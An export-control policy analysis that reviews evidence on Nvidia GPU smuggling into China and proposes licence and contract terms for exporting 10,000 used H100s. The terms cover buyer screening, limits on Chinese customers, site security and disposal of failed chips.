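SemiAnalysis has published only part of its evidence. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) compared trade statistics and found that China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports exporting to China. Some gap is normal, because Taiwan records where it ships a server and China records where it was made. A server that goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China therefore counts as trade between Taiwan and China only in China's figures. The category also includes ordinary servers, but units arriving from Indonesia and Malaysia averaged $350,000 to $450,000, far too much for most ordinary servers and about right for an eight-GPU AI server.

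Nanos and colleagues put this trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. If it were all eight-GPU servers, it would amount to about 200,000 to 250,000 GPUs, drawing 0.3 to 0.4 gigawatts. The public data therefore support roughly a quarter of the 1.5 gigawatts, and the rest depends on earlier years and on private data that outsiders can't check. Some of the imports may also have been legal, since Nvidia delivered licensed H200s to China in the same year.

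| Estimate | Period | Amount | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Epoch AI | To end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Financial Times | Three months of 2025 | Over $1 billion | None given |
| Patel and colleagues | To November 2026 | Over 1.5 gigawatts | None given |

The estimates disagree less than they seem to, because they cover different periods and smuggling appears to have grown quickly. Epoch AI's median estimate is 159,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 480,000 for 2025. Epoch AI thinks that Hopper GPUs made up about 83% of smuggled chips in 2024, but that Blackwells made up roughly half in 2025, so the average smuggled chip provided more computing power.

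The implied shares of Chinese computing power differ more. Grunewald and Fist's median estimate for 2024 is 6% of the inference capacity and 10% of the training capacity that China acquired. Epoch AI's median estimate is about a third of all the computing power China had by the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis' figure would imply about half or more, though legal and domestic supply also grew in 2026. None of these shares includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

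### What prosecutors allege and what they have proved

On 1 October 2026 the US Department of Justice announced charges against the owner of Earthmade Computer, a small Californian company (*California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer*, 2026). Prosecutors allege that in 2023 and 2024 he sent servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore, using documents that falsely stated who would receive them. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) reports that the servers contained A100s, H100s and gaming GPUs.

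According to the indictment, as reported in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026), two Malaysian shipping companies paid Earthmade more than $176 million in ten months of 2024. One order was for 27 servers at about $7.6 million, or $281,000 each. If the other servers cost the same, the alleged $300 million would buy about 1,070 of them, not far short of the 1,250 in the example shipment. If the allegations are true, one small reseller can divert a shipment of about that size, and the arrest came two years after the payments.

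A larger case involves servers made by the American company Supermicro. Federal agents arrested one of its co-founders in March 2026 (Fortune, 2026), and prosecutors charged him and two others with conspiring to divert servers to China. The indictment covers $2.5 billion of sales to a front company but explicitly traces only $510 million of servers to China, according to Epoch AI, although prosecutors say most of the servers went there. The defendants allegedly used replica servers to pass US inspections after the real ones had left, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026).

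Megaspeed is the most disputed case. This Singapore company rented Nvidia GPUs to Alibaba and other Chinese firms, which was generally legal. According to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026), it imported at least 136,000 GPUs, worth $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request and found about 86,000 of them, but could not find the other 50,000. Nvidia said it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers.

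Nvidia later said that it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but it did not say how many it found there. Its co-founder Jensen Huang says the company counted every chip, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. Some US officials believe a former Megaspeed executive had links to Chinese intelligence, according to Oreskovic (2026), in *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*. An independent count would be stronger evidence than Huang's statement.

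On 8 December 2026, the US Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) connected the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases. The new indictment adds a Chinese businessman who allegedly financed servers for Megaspeed and its customers and arranged the servers' shipment to China. Prosecutors say some of those customers had ties to the Chinese military. The charges do not accuse Nvidia or Huang of taking part. One defendant is awaiting trial and the other two are at large.

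These two cases account for about 252,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's list, and prosecutors have not proved either in court. If Nvidia did find the missing Megaspeed chips, the total falls to about 171,000. If some of the missing chips were in the Supermicro servers, the list counts them twice. The figure for a smaller case, Hao Global, is based on a plea deal, but it is only 1,776 H100s, less than 1% of the total.

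C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, used official records rather than accusations. It found 50 shipments of restricted GPUs that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months. These numbers are tiny, but they don't show that little smuggling has happened, because a careful smuggler would not appear in public documents.

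### Whether used chips are riskier than new ones

A used GPU may have had several owners, each of whom checked only the next buyer, if anyone, whereas the manufacturer of a new GPU usually wants to know where it went. Oreskovic reports that Huang told senators diversion was hard for Nvidia to control because it probably came from its "customer's customer's customer". The buyer of a used chip is at least one sale further from the manufacturer than the buyer of a new one.

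According to Grunewald, Chinese financing filings indicate that a subsidiary of an online alcohol retailer sold banned Nvidia servers to a drone distributor, which rents them out in China to the AI developer Moonshot. Moonshot disputes this. Export controls would apply to the servers at every step, but a seller several owners after the original export may have no record of it and little idea that it needed a licence.

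Resale also breaks large orders into small ones, which attract less attention. According to Epoch AI, a smuggler's order for 2,400 H100s was big enough to trigger an on-site inspection by Nvidia. The shipments C4ADS found averaged about $268,000, roughly the price of one new H100 server. A dealer with 1,250 used servers can sell them one at a time, and no single sale would look unusual.

Owners of used chips also have less to lose by dropping out of contact with the manufacturer. The owner of a new server needs the manufacturer for warranty repairs and may want to buy the next generation. A server bought used and "as is" may have no warranty. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* proposes certifying distributors and requiring approved shipping firms to secure the initial sale of chips, but these measures would be less effective once a chip reaches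 its third owner.

China has a ready market for these chips. Selling controlled chips is not illegal there, according to Epoch AI. Chinese companies rebuild second-hand A100s and H100s for inference, and demand for them surged after regulators discouraged purchases of the H20, according to a Digitimes report cited by Tom's Hardware. An H100 has three to nearly seven times the H20's AI performance, and developers can keep using the Nvidia software they already know. When smuggling became harder in mid-2026, buyers even repurposed gaming GPUs, according to James.

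GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) describes independent repair shops in China that salvage parts from dead circuit boards of banned GPUs. Failed boards from an old fleet could end up in these shops. At Meta's failure rates, 10,000 H100s would produce 600 to 900 failures a year. An operator could unknowingly supply the shops by selling failed boards as scrap, or could falsely report working chips as dead.

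However, smugglers earn much more from new chips. Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, found B300 servers offered for up to $3.4 million, five to six times the US price, which leaves a margin of about $2.8 million. An A100 server sold in China for at most $82,000 in June. Eight A100s and the other server hardware cost about $50,000 at the price of the 9,600 A100s on eBay, which leaves a margin of about $32,000. A smuggler would have to sell nearly 90 A100 servers to earn as much as from one B300 server. The margin on H100s is presumably somewhere in between.

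Older chips also take up more space and use more power for the same work. Matching the computing power of one B300 server takes three or four H100 servers, and someone has to hide, ship and install each one. The extra work and electricity might deter a buyer who could get newer chips, but many Chinese companies are shorter of chips than of electricity.

Most of the large alleged smuggling cases involved new chips from what was then the current generation. This suggests that smugglers prefer such chips, but investigators may also be missing used ones because they move in small lots. There have also been few large batches of used H100s to steal.

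For the example shipment, the risk depends more on how many times the chips are sold than on their age. The seller is an American cloud company that has run these servers for years and should have the serial number of every GPU. If it sells the servers directly to an operator that installs them, its records may be better than those for new servers that have passed through two distributors. The risk rises sharply if the operator resells them, or if the American company sells to a broker who only promises to find an operator.

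### The expected loss from 10,000 H100s

The expected loss is the share of chips that an official expects to be diverted, multiplied by 10,000. We can judge its size by comparing it with the computing power China already has. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and domestic production by the end of 2025. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents brings the total to about 1.9 million.

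China's legal imports include the H20s it bought between the chip's introduction in 2024 and the US restrictions of April 2025, which together have the computing power of about 220,000 H100s. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 licensed H200s had entered mainland China by November 2026. An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so each counts as one H100.

| Share diverted | H100s lost | Share of China's stock | Compared with legal H20 imports | Compared with licensed H200s in mainland China |
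|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 0.005% | 0.05% | 0.25% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 0.05% | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 0.26% | 2.3% | 12.5% |

Even at 50%, one shipment would add little to China's total. The comparison with H200s is more concerning, because 5,000 H100s would be an eighth of what China received under a policy that took months to negotiate. Smuggled chips would also carry none of the conditions on those H200 licences.

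A diversion rate that is tolerable for one sale may not be tolerable for a programme of exporting old chips, which would involve many shipments. Fifty shipments of this size would total 500,000 H100s. If 1% were diverted, China would gain 5,000. At 10% it would gain 50,000, more than all the licensed H200s that had reached the mainland, and at 50% it would gain 250,000, more than all those H20s.

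Epoch AI's median estimate is that about 3% of the world's AI computing power has been smuggled into China, which gives a rough average for any chip. The rate for sales to smaller foreign operators should be higher, because much of the world's stock belongs to large American companies that are unlikely to smuggle it. At the high end, Nvidia could not find 37% of Megaspeed's GPUs in its first audit, and prosecutors say the front company in the Supermicro case sent most of its servers to China.

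The losses also tend to be uneven. A real data-centre operator may lose a few chips to theft or careless scrapping, whereas a front company will divert most of what it gets. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the buyer is honest and loses 1%, and a 10% chance that it is a front and diverts 60%. These figures are only illustrative:

expected loss = (0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 60%) × 10,000 = 690 H100s

Fronts account for 600 of those 690. If better screening cut the chance of a front from 10% to 2%, the expected loss would fall to about 220. Stopping every loss at honest operators without improving screening would only reduce it to 600. This is a strong reason to put most of the effort into checking the buyer before the chips are exported.

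Measuring a loss as a share of national computing power can also understate the harm. Most of the universities and institutes in C4ADS's records have ties to the Chinese government and its defence industry, and they bought dozens of chips rather than thousands. If 1% of this shipment were lost, a weapons laboratory that needs one or two servers could get them. Export controls probably can't stop purchases that small, even if this shipment never goes ahead, but they can make a large cluster hard to assemble. If 50% were lost, the 5,000 missing H100s would be less than a third of the 16,384 that Meta used to train Llama 3.

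If half the chips were diverted, the partner country's fleet could serve about 12 million people with the small open model instead of 24 million, so a government that wants the service has its own reason to keep the chips in the country.

### Warning signs before shipment

Checks before shipment matter because investigators usually get involved too late to stop a diversion. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that in several recent cases, investigators reconstructed the diversion from shipping and payment records months or years later, when the chips had already gone.

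The easiest check is whether the buyer has enough data-centre capacity for the chips. The example shipment of 10,000 GPUs needs about 13.7 megawatts, including cooling. A buyer with a 5-megawatt hall could run only about 3,650 of them, so the other 6,350 would have to go somewhere else. The same calculation works for a company's whole stock of GPUs. At an H100's power draw, Megaspeed's 136,000 GPUs would have needed about 186 megawatts.

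The check can also work for a whole country. A Bangkok firm called OBON reportedly received at least $2.5 billion of servers in the Supermicro case. Grunewald calculates that the servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts, when Thailand's total data-centre capacity was only a few hundred megawatts. Comparing the order with public capacity figures could have raised doubts about where the servers were going.

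Passing this test shows only that the chips could fit, because the hall may already be full or the buyer may have shown the same lease to several sellers. The seller should therefore ask the building's owner and the power company to confirm the space and the connection, and should ship in batches as the hall comes online. Used H100s lose value while they sit in a warehouse, so the seller should expect a convincing explanation from an operator who wants all 10,000 six months before the power is ready.

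Ownership checks need to go further than the legal test, which is based on where the buyer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters. Megaspeed was nominally Singaporean, but when reporters visited its office in 2025 they found two employees, who said that most of the directors were in China, according to Grunewald. C4ADS also found that the company had a complex set of ultimate owners with possible ties to China. Alibaba had reportedly lent Megaspeed money and taken its Malaysian business as collateral. A lender with that kind of collateral may end up controlling the chips without being the buyer's parent.

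An official should ask who is paying for the chips, who could seize them if the buyer defaults, and who has already agreed to use them. A firm with an operating history, audited accounts and local customers is a much safer buyer than one a few directors set up last year. Some new companies are honest, and they could start with a smaller order.

A country's enforcement record is harder to interpret. Prosecutions show that smuggling happened, but also that authorities were looking for it. Taiwanese indictments describe smugglers routing 64 B300 servers through Japan, a close US ally where no country licence applies. Authorities intercepted 56 of those servers, according to *64 Nvidia B300 servers routed through Japan for smuggling into China* (Morales, 2026), but 74 servers in all reached China. *Chinese smugglers turn to Europe as Nvidia ends shipments to Southeast Asia* (Morales, 2026) reports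 that smugglers are now looking to Europe, so a clean record may just mean that smugglers have not needed to use that country yet.

The United States has few officers abroad to check on exported chips. Grunewald and Fist found that in 2025 BIS had six export control officers for all of East, South and South-East Asia. Officials considering a sale should ask whether the host country has a law against re-exporting the chips, whether it has ever enforced it, and whether it would let US officers inspect the data centre.

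Indonesia looks worst of the three destinations on trade data, because China records expensive servers arriving from there. None of the cases above involves Saudi Arabia, but it received permission for very large purchases only in November 2025, so problems have had little time to surface. India's record is worse than its easy licence treatment suggests. Some of the shipments C4ADS described went through India, and Grunewald and Fist note that an Indian pharmaceutical company reportedly sent nearly 9,000 AI chips worth $300 million to Russia in six months.

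A good Indian operator with a powered data hall and known customers could still be a suitable buyer, and is probably safer than an unknown firm in a country with a better record. But a sale to India needs no country licence, so BIS may never review it, and the American seller would have to make these checks itself.

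## Setting terms for who may use the chips and how the site is protected

An operator can rent its chips to Chinese companies over a network without moving any out of its building. Since 19 November 2026, a data centre has needed a US licence to supply such companies with more than about 758 H100s, under 8% of the example shipment. US rules cover much less about how an operator should guard its site, protect the models it runs and dispose of old chips, so those terms have to come from licence conditions or the sales contract.

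### Why renting was outside export law

A company in Shenzhen can rent a GPU in Malaysia without the GPU leaving Malaysia. BIS concluded in 2009 that supplying computing power in this way fell outside its regulations, and repeated that view in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company unable to buy H100s could therefore rent thousands of them.

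In May 2025 BIS warned that a cloud company might need a licence if it knew that a Chinese customer was training a model for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, but few customers would disclose that. *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026) describes how many Chinese developers came to rely on capacity rented outside China to train their models.

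The November 2026 rule narrows this freedom by regulating the chips instead of the rental service. A change of use counts as an in-country transfer, so if a large Chinese customer starts renting the chips, BIS can treat that as a transfer even if no server moves.

### The limit on Chinese customers

The rule added section 744.24 to the export regulations. It requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer 3A090 chips anywhere in the world if the company doing so knows they will go into a data centre that supplies more than 12 million TPP to certain customers. Those customers are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China. "Knowledge" in US export law includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller can't avoid the rule by not asking.

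The limit of 12 million TPP is equivalent to about 758 H100s, 2,404 A100s or 333 B200s. For H100s, the largest whole number under the limit is 757, so an operator with the example shipment could rent at most 94 complete servers to Chinese companies without a licence. Officials review applications above the limit case by case.

The limit also applies across "linked data centres", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Suppose the operator rents Chinese companies 300 H100s at a site in Mumbai and 500 at a site in Chennai. Each site is well under the limit, but if the two are linked, the total is 12.7 million TPP and the operator needs a licence. The firm suggests operators with several sites consider separating the computing power they sell to Chinese customers from the rest.

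The rule also covers later changes of use. If the operator serves only Indian customers in 2027 and wants to rent 2,000 H100s to a Chinese carmaker in 2028, it needs a licence first. This applies to whoever has the chips at the time, including a third or fourth owner that had no part in the original export. It also applies if the chips have been built into a foreign server. US rules often exempt foreign products that contain only a small share of American parts, but section 744.24 has no such exemption.

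The rules exempt commercial recommender systems, the models that online shops and social media companies use to choose which products or videos to show. The Bureau of Industry and Security considers them less of a security threat. But the GPUs that run them can also train a language model, and an operator that rents out whole servers may not be able to tell what its customer is using them for. If a Chinese social media company rented 3,000 H100s under this exemption, the operator would need at least a contractual limit on their use and a way to check compliance.

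Data centres already above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence if they want to continue. Those that miss the deadline "face future export restrictions", which matters most to an operator that plans to buy more American chips. It matters less to one that has just filled its building with used H100s and may not need more for years. The example operator would not get this grace period, because its service would begin after the rule was published.

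### What the limit still allows

With 757 H100s, a Chinese company could repeat the training of V3, a model released in December 2024 by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, in about five months. This estimate uses DeepSeek's report that the training took about 2.8 million hours of GPU time on H800s, which have the same arithmetic speed as H100s. The same number of H100s could serve about 1.8 million people with the small open model from the earlier capacity estimates. V3 is now two years old, so the limit still rules out training a frontier model at one site in a reasonable time. However, a company could still rent 757 H100s from each of several unconnected operators, which would work well for inference but badly for a single large training run.

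It is also unclear whether the limit applies to each Chinese customer separately or to all of them together. Morrison Foerster describes a limit on what a data centre supplies to Chinese "companies", while EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026) refers to what it supplies to "a company". If ten unrelated Chinese customers each rent 100 H100s, the operator needs a licence on the first reading but not on the second. The word "aggregate" in the rule supports the first reading, so a careful operator should add up what it supplies to all its Chinese customers.

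Shared services are harder to count than whole servers. TPP measures speed, so the limit most naturally applies to the chips in use at one time. If Chinese customers of a chatbot use 3 million tokens a second at their busiest, and each H100 handles 6,362, their use equals about 470 H100s. BIS could make this much easier by publishing a conversion method, and operators could ask for one in their comments on the rule.

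The January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) is more lenient towards Chinese companies that rent chips than towards those that own them. If Tencent wanted to own H100s in Jakarta, officials would apply a presumption of denial. If it wanted to rent 1,000 from an Indonesian operator, they would review the application case by case. It could rent 757 without any application. This difference is reasonable because an operator can cut off a tenant more easily than anyone can recover chips from an owner.

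### Nvidia's stricter demands

Nvidia had begun to limit Chinese tenants before the rule appeared. In early November the Financial Times reported that the company was telling cloud operators to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies. According to Stan, the requirement applied only to new contracts, and Nvidia's sales staff passed it on verbally. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied it. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* that foreign cloud companies objected that the requirement would "definitely hurt business".

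For a large site, this quota was much looser than current law. An operator with 10,000 H100s could have rented 4,900 to Chinese companies, more than six times the number that now requires a licence. For a site with fewer than about 1,550 H100s, the quota was stricter than current law.

Within a week of the rule taking effect, sellers of Nvidia chips went further and told cloud operators they would supply no GPUs if any of the capacity would go to Chinese companies, according to a CNBC report cited in Stan (2026), *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*. Nvidia also began to demand lists of customers and their capacity needs before allocating chips, and can take chips back if a data centre falls behind schedule, according to a report by The Information relayed in Faisal (2026), *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*.

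A total ban on Chinese tenants is easier to check than a limit, because one Chinese tenant on the customer list is enough to show a breach. But it also excludes harmless customers, such as a Chinese-owned factory in Indonesia that wants a chatbot for its staff, and it costs operators money. B300 rental prices fell about 7% in a month as operators in Asia looked for American customers to replace Chinese ones.

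These demands work because operators want more of Nvidia's newest chips. A company that buys only used H100s from an American cloud company has no contract with Nvidia to lose. The American seller would have to write similar terms into its own contract, and would have less leverage to enforce them after the sale.

### Approving a data centre in advance

The United States approves data centres before they buy chips through its validated end user programme. A validated end user is a foreign company that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has vetted, so exporters can ship to it under one general authorisation instead of applying each time. The programme began in 2007 for selected buyers in China and later added India. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* opened it to data centres in October 2024.

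An operator may have to provide detailed information about its customers, security and compliance procedures, according to Export Compliance Daily (2024). The host government must assure the United States that the technology will be safe. Several US departments review each application together, and data centres in arms-embargoed countries cannot apply. Validated end users also have to keep records and accept visits by American officials.

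The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (the AI Diffusion Rule) split the validated end user programme in two. Universal validated end users, from the United States and its closest allies, could build data centres in many countries under one approval. National validated end users, from most other countries, needed a separate approval for each country where they built. A universal user had to give BIS 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries. It could keep no more than 25% of its AI computing power outside the closest allies, and no more than 7% in any one country outside that group. An American company would therefore have needed the equivalent of about 143,000 H100s in total to place 10,000 in India. Only the largest cloud companies could have used universal status for a shipment of this size.

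These conditions were still in the regulations on 26 August 2026, according to CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces trade rules. The November rule probably removed them along with most of the AI Diffusion Rule. The October 2024 programme is older than the AI Diffusion Rule and may have survived, but an applicant should ask BIS which version applies before spending money on an application.

No data-centre operator is publicly known to have become a validated end user since 2024. The largest Gulf purchases went ahead through approvals for individual companies instead. One reason may be that operators are reluctant to spend a year on inspections and paperwork for a status that might not last. In August 2025 BIS revoked it for the Chinese factories of the South Korean chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix, with four months' notice.

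An ordinary licence is probably less work for a single purchase of used chips. The programme would suit a Saudi operator that planned to buy old GPUs every year. An Indian operator needs no country licence, so the programme offers it little, and the United States cannot use the programme to persuade it to accept inspections.

### What the Gulf agreements require

The agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are the closest precedents, but the governments have published few of the terms. In May 2025 the UAE agreed to align its national security rules with American ones and protect US technology against diversion. It also promised to invest in American data centres at least as large as those it built at home. Reuters reported a preliminary plan for up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to the Emirati company G42 and the rest to American companies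 operating there.

When the Commerce Department authorised sales to G42 and the Saudi company Humain in November 2025, it said both had to meet rigorous security and reporting requirements, which BIS would monitor. It did not publish the requirements. The US and Saudi governments also announced an AI partnership that month, but the announcement described goals more than conditions.

More is known about G42's earlier agreement with Microsoft, which invested $1.5 billion in the company in April 2024. The two companies signed a binding assurance agreement developed with both governments. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that G42 would have to check who its customers were and keep Chinese companies from using the technology to train models. Microsoft could seek financial penalties through arbitration in London. Smith also described a possible "vault within a vault", a separate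 part of the data centre with tightly restricted access to the chips and model weights.

G42 has since set up what it calls a Regulated Technology Environment, a compliance system for handling American chips. The company presents it as meeting US requirements, but outsiders can't judge that without seeing the requirements or the audit results. No one has disclosed the number of inspections, the limits on foreign customers, or the point at which a breach would stop further deliveries.

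Older chips have already gone to the UAE under such terms. Microsoft said in 2025 that, under licences from the Biden administration, it had built up a mix of A100s, H100s and H200s there with computing power equivalent to 21,500 A100s. That is about 6,800 H100s, not far below the example shipment. But Microsoft owned and ran those chips, and it bought them for its own use rather than passing on retired ones.

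Secrecy may make sense for details such as guard rotas, but smaller partners, such as a bank in Jakarta or a ministry in Nairobi, can't copy terms they have never seen, and they have no head of state negotiating for them. BIS could publish a standard version of the terms with the sensitive parts removed.

### Sale, lease or operation by an American company

Even good terms are of little use if nobody can act when an operator breaks them. The three main arrangements differ in who has the power to act.

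| Arrangement | Who can cut off a forbidden customer | Who can recover the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Sale to a local operator | The local operator | Host-country authorities |
| Lease, with a local operator running the site | The local operator, under pressure from the owner | The American owner, usually with help from local courts |
| An American company owns and runs the site | The American company, within minutes | The American company, unless the host government prevents it |

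After a sale, the American company can withhold spare parts and refuse further business, and BIS can blacklist the buyer. These threats may deter an operator with a long-term business, but they will do little to deter a front company that its owners plan to close next year.

A lease keeps the chips in American ownership, which helps most if the operator fails, because the operator's creditors have no right to seize chips it doesn't own. Alibaba reportedly took Megaspeed's Malaysian business as collateral for a loan, and a lease could have kept the chips out of such a deal. But to recover leased chips, the owner still has to get into a locked site in another country. If the operator has already sold them, claiming ownership in a Virginia court will not bring them back quickly.

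If an American company runs the site, it controls the accounts and can close one immediately. Its staff can also see when a server goes missing. This arrangement is the safest for the United States, but it gives the partner the least control.

Partners reasonably fear being cut off. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it that India had not adopted. Microsoft restored the services about a week later, after Nayara went to court. A government that saw this has good reason to want chips that no foreign company can switch off, which is one of the main attractions of buying used H100s instead of renting new ones.

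A sale is acceptable if the buyer is an established operator with known customers and a building that already has power. A new company should start by leasing fewer chips, and could buy them after a year or two of clean inspections.

### Checking customers

The November rule requires data centres to carry out robust due diligence on customers, including checking whether people in China or the other listed countries own them directly or indirectly. *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026) reported that Nvidia had warned buyers they could face lawsuits for serving Chinese clients.

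Most users of the chips in the example shipment would be people asking a chatbot questions, and checking each of them would be pointless. The operator should concentrate on organisations that rent whole servers. With 1,250 servers, it could have at most 1,250 such customers at a time, few enough for a small team to check. For each one, the operator should identify the ultimate parent, the source of payment and the intended use. It should repeat the check when ownership changes or the customer asks for much more capacity.

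A Chinese company could avoid these checks by renting through several shell companies. Twenty firms with 100 H100s each might look unrelated but pay from the same bank account, connect from the same network or start and stop work together. The operator should add up the GPUs rented by linked accounts before comparing the total with the limit. Companies that resell computing power need the same treatment, because the operator otherwise sees only the reseller's name. A contract can require resellers to identify their large customers and allow an auditor to confirm those identities.

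The location of a company's headquarters can also be misleading. Some AI start-ups founded in China have moved to Singapore, and a genuine move takes a company outside section 744.24 even if its founders and engineers are Chinese. An operator should ask where the company's managers work, who can appoint them, and whether a Chinese parent will receive the trained model. It should not refuse customers because of their nationality.

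It seems better for the United States to let the operator serve foreign customers after checking them than to require it to reserve most of its capacity for local users. Reserving capacity would fit the purpose of the export and prevent a repeat of what happened in Malaysia, but it would leave chips idle if local demand is weak. At October's American rents, the operator would forgo $24 million a year on 1,000 idle H100s, which would tempt it to break the rule.

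A partner government may not want American officials to have a list of every ministry and bank that uses its national AI service. An independent auditor could hold the full list and report only totals, large Chinese customers and suspected breaches. The operator would need to record who used which GPUs and when, but would not have to keep the contents of their conversations for this purpose.

### Protecting the site and its models

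Most models on this fleet would probably be open, so a thief would gain nothing by stealing weights that anyone can download. The operator would still have to protect users' conversations and prevent tampering, as any good data centre should. The site would need stronger protection if an American developer placed a closed model there, or if a ministry trained a private model on tax or health records.

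The November rule removed the export control on model weights, so the developer of a closed model would have to set its own security terms. Many would probably refuse to put their best models on servers they do not control, and would offer access from their own data centres instead.

Unlike the A100, the H100 supports confidential computing, in which the chip works with a protected part of the server's main processor to keep data and model weights encrypted outside the protected area. The model's owner can check that the server is running approved software before sending it the decryption key. This protects the weights from a dishonest administrator much better than a password does.

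The encryption is weaker against someone who can open the server. In October 2025 researchers showed they could defeat the protections in several current server processors by attaching inexpensive equipment to the memory, and that the attack also undermined Nvidia's checks. An operator that owns the building can open its own servers, so the encryption has to be combined with locked racks, cameras, seals that show when someone has opened a machine, and a rule that nobody works on the servers alone.

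Limiting how fast data can leave a server also makes a model harder to steal. A chatbot sends out very little text compared with the size of its model. At full capacity on the small model, an eight-GPU H100 server produces about 5,700 output tokens a second, or roughly 0.2 megabits. If the operator capped each server at 1 megabit a second, users would not notice, but copying a 552-gigabyte model out of one server would take 51 days. A thief who controlled all 1,250 servers could divide the model between them and finish in about an hour, so the site also needs an overall limit and an alarm. The method works badly for customers who generate video or need to download large files.

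These measures cost much less if the operator puts closed models in a separate hall. A hundred servers with strict access would hold 800 H100s, and the other 1,150 servers could run open models under ordinary commercial security. Requiring the highest standard everywhere would needlessly raise the cost of services such as a school chatbot.

### Resale, buy-back and disposal

Export law requires a licence for some resales, but an Indian owner can sell H100s to another Indian company without one. The original contract should therefore require the seller's consent before the buyer resells the chips, moves them or uses them as security for a loan. It should also require any later owner to accept the same terms, which would otherwise bind only the first buyer.

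Contract penalties are unlikely to deter smuggling by themselves. Suppose an H100 server sells for $100,000 more in China than in the partner country, and smuggling it carries a 25% chance of detection. The penalty would have to be at least $400,000 per server to remove the expected profit, which is more than twice the server's price. Few operators could pay that for 1,250 servers. If regular checks raised the chance of detection to 90%, a penalty of about $111,000 per server would be enough. These figures are illustrative, but a seller should probably put more effort into finding breaches than into writing large fines into the contract.

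A buy-back clause gives an operator an easy way to get rid of old chips. The American company could promise to make an offer before the operator sells to anyone else. The offer would have to be close to the local market price, or the operator would go to a broker instead. But the company could not realistically match Chinese prices. Even at the $82,000 that some A100 servers fetched in China in June, buying back all 1,250 H100 servers would cost $103 million, about half the original price of the shipment. A buy-back would therefore prevent careless resale by honest operators, but it would not stop a smuggler.

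Failed chips need separate rules because repair shops in China can salvage parts from them. BIS's guidance of May 2026 lets genuine data-centre operators continue to store and dispose of advanced chips, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items*. A contract should go further and require the operator to record each failed GPU's serial number and destroy its processor and memory in front of a witness, after which a recycler can still recover the metals.

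Sending the failed boards back to America may not be possible. The Basel Convention, a treaty on international trade in waste, has covered all electronic waste since January 2025 and generally requires the importing country's consent before a shipment leaves. It also bars parties from trading such waste with non-parties unless they have a separate agreement. India, Saudi Arabia and Indonesia are parties, but the United States is not. Scrapped boards would count as waste, but boards that the American company takes back for repair may not.

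The treaty affects the original shipment too. Working servers for reuse are generally not waste, but the exporter should have test results for each machine to prove that it works, and should pack the machines to protect them. An untested batch could be held at the port as illegal waste. India also restricts imports of many second-hand computers, so a buyer there may need government permission.

### Terms for the 10,000 H100s

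The following terms assume a sale to an established local operator. For Saudi Arabia or Indonesia, BIS could make them conditions of the licence. For India, they would have to be in the contract, and a seller that insisted on them might lose the deal to a competitor that did not. BIS could reduce that risk by publishing standard terms and treating a seller that uses them as having done its due diligence.

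| Term | Reason | Cost to the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Servers arrive in batches, as the operator proves it has space and power | Chips in a warehouse are easy to divert | A slower start |
| All Chinese-headquartered customers together use at most 500 H100s | Leaves a margin for counting errors below the legal limit of 757 | Up to $6 million a year in rent, compared with using the full limit |
| The operator checks the ultimate parent of anyone renting a whole server, including through resellers | Shell companies can hide the real user | A small compliance team and some lost customers |
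| An independent auditor sees customer and GPU records and visits twice a year, sometimes without notice | The operator should not be the only judge of its own compliance | Audit fees and some loss of privacy |
| Locked racks, cameras and two people present for any work on servers | Protects both chips and users' data | Building work and more staff |
| Closed models run only in a separate, stricter hall | Their weights are worth stealing | Extra cost for those servers, and perhaps no access to the best closed models |
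| No resale, move or secured loan without the seller's consent | Keeps the terms attached to the chips | A lower resale price and more expensive borrowing |
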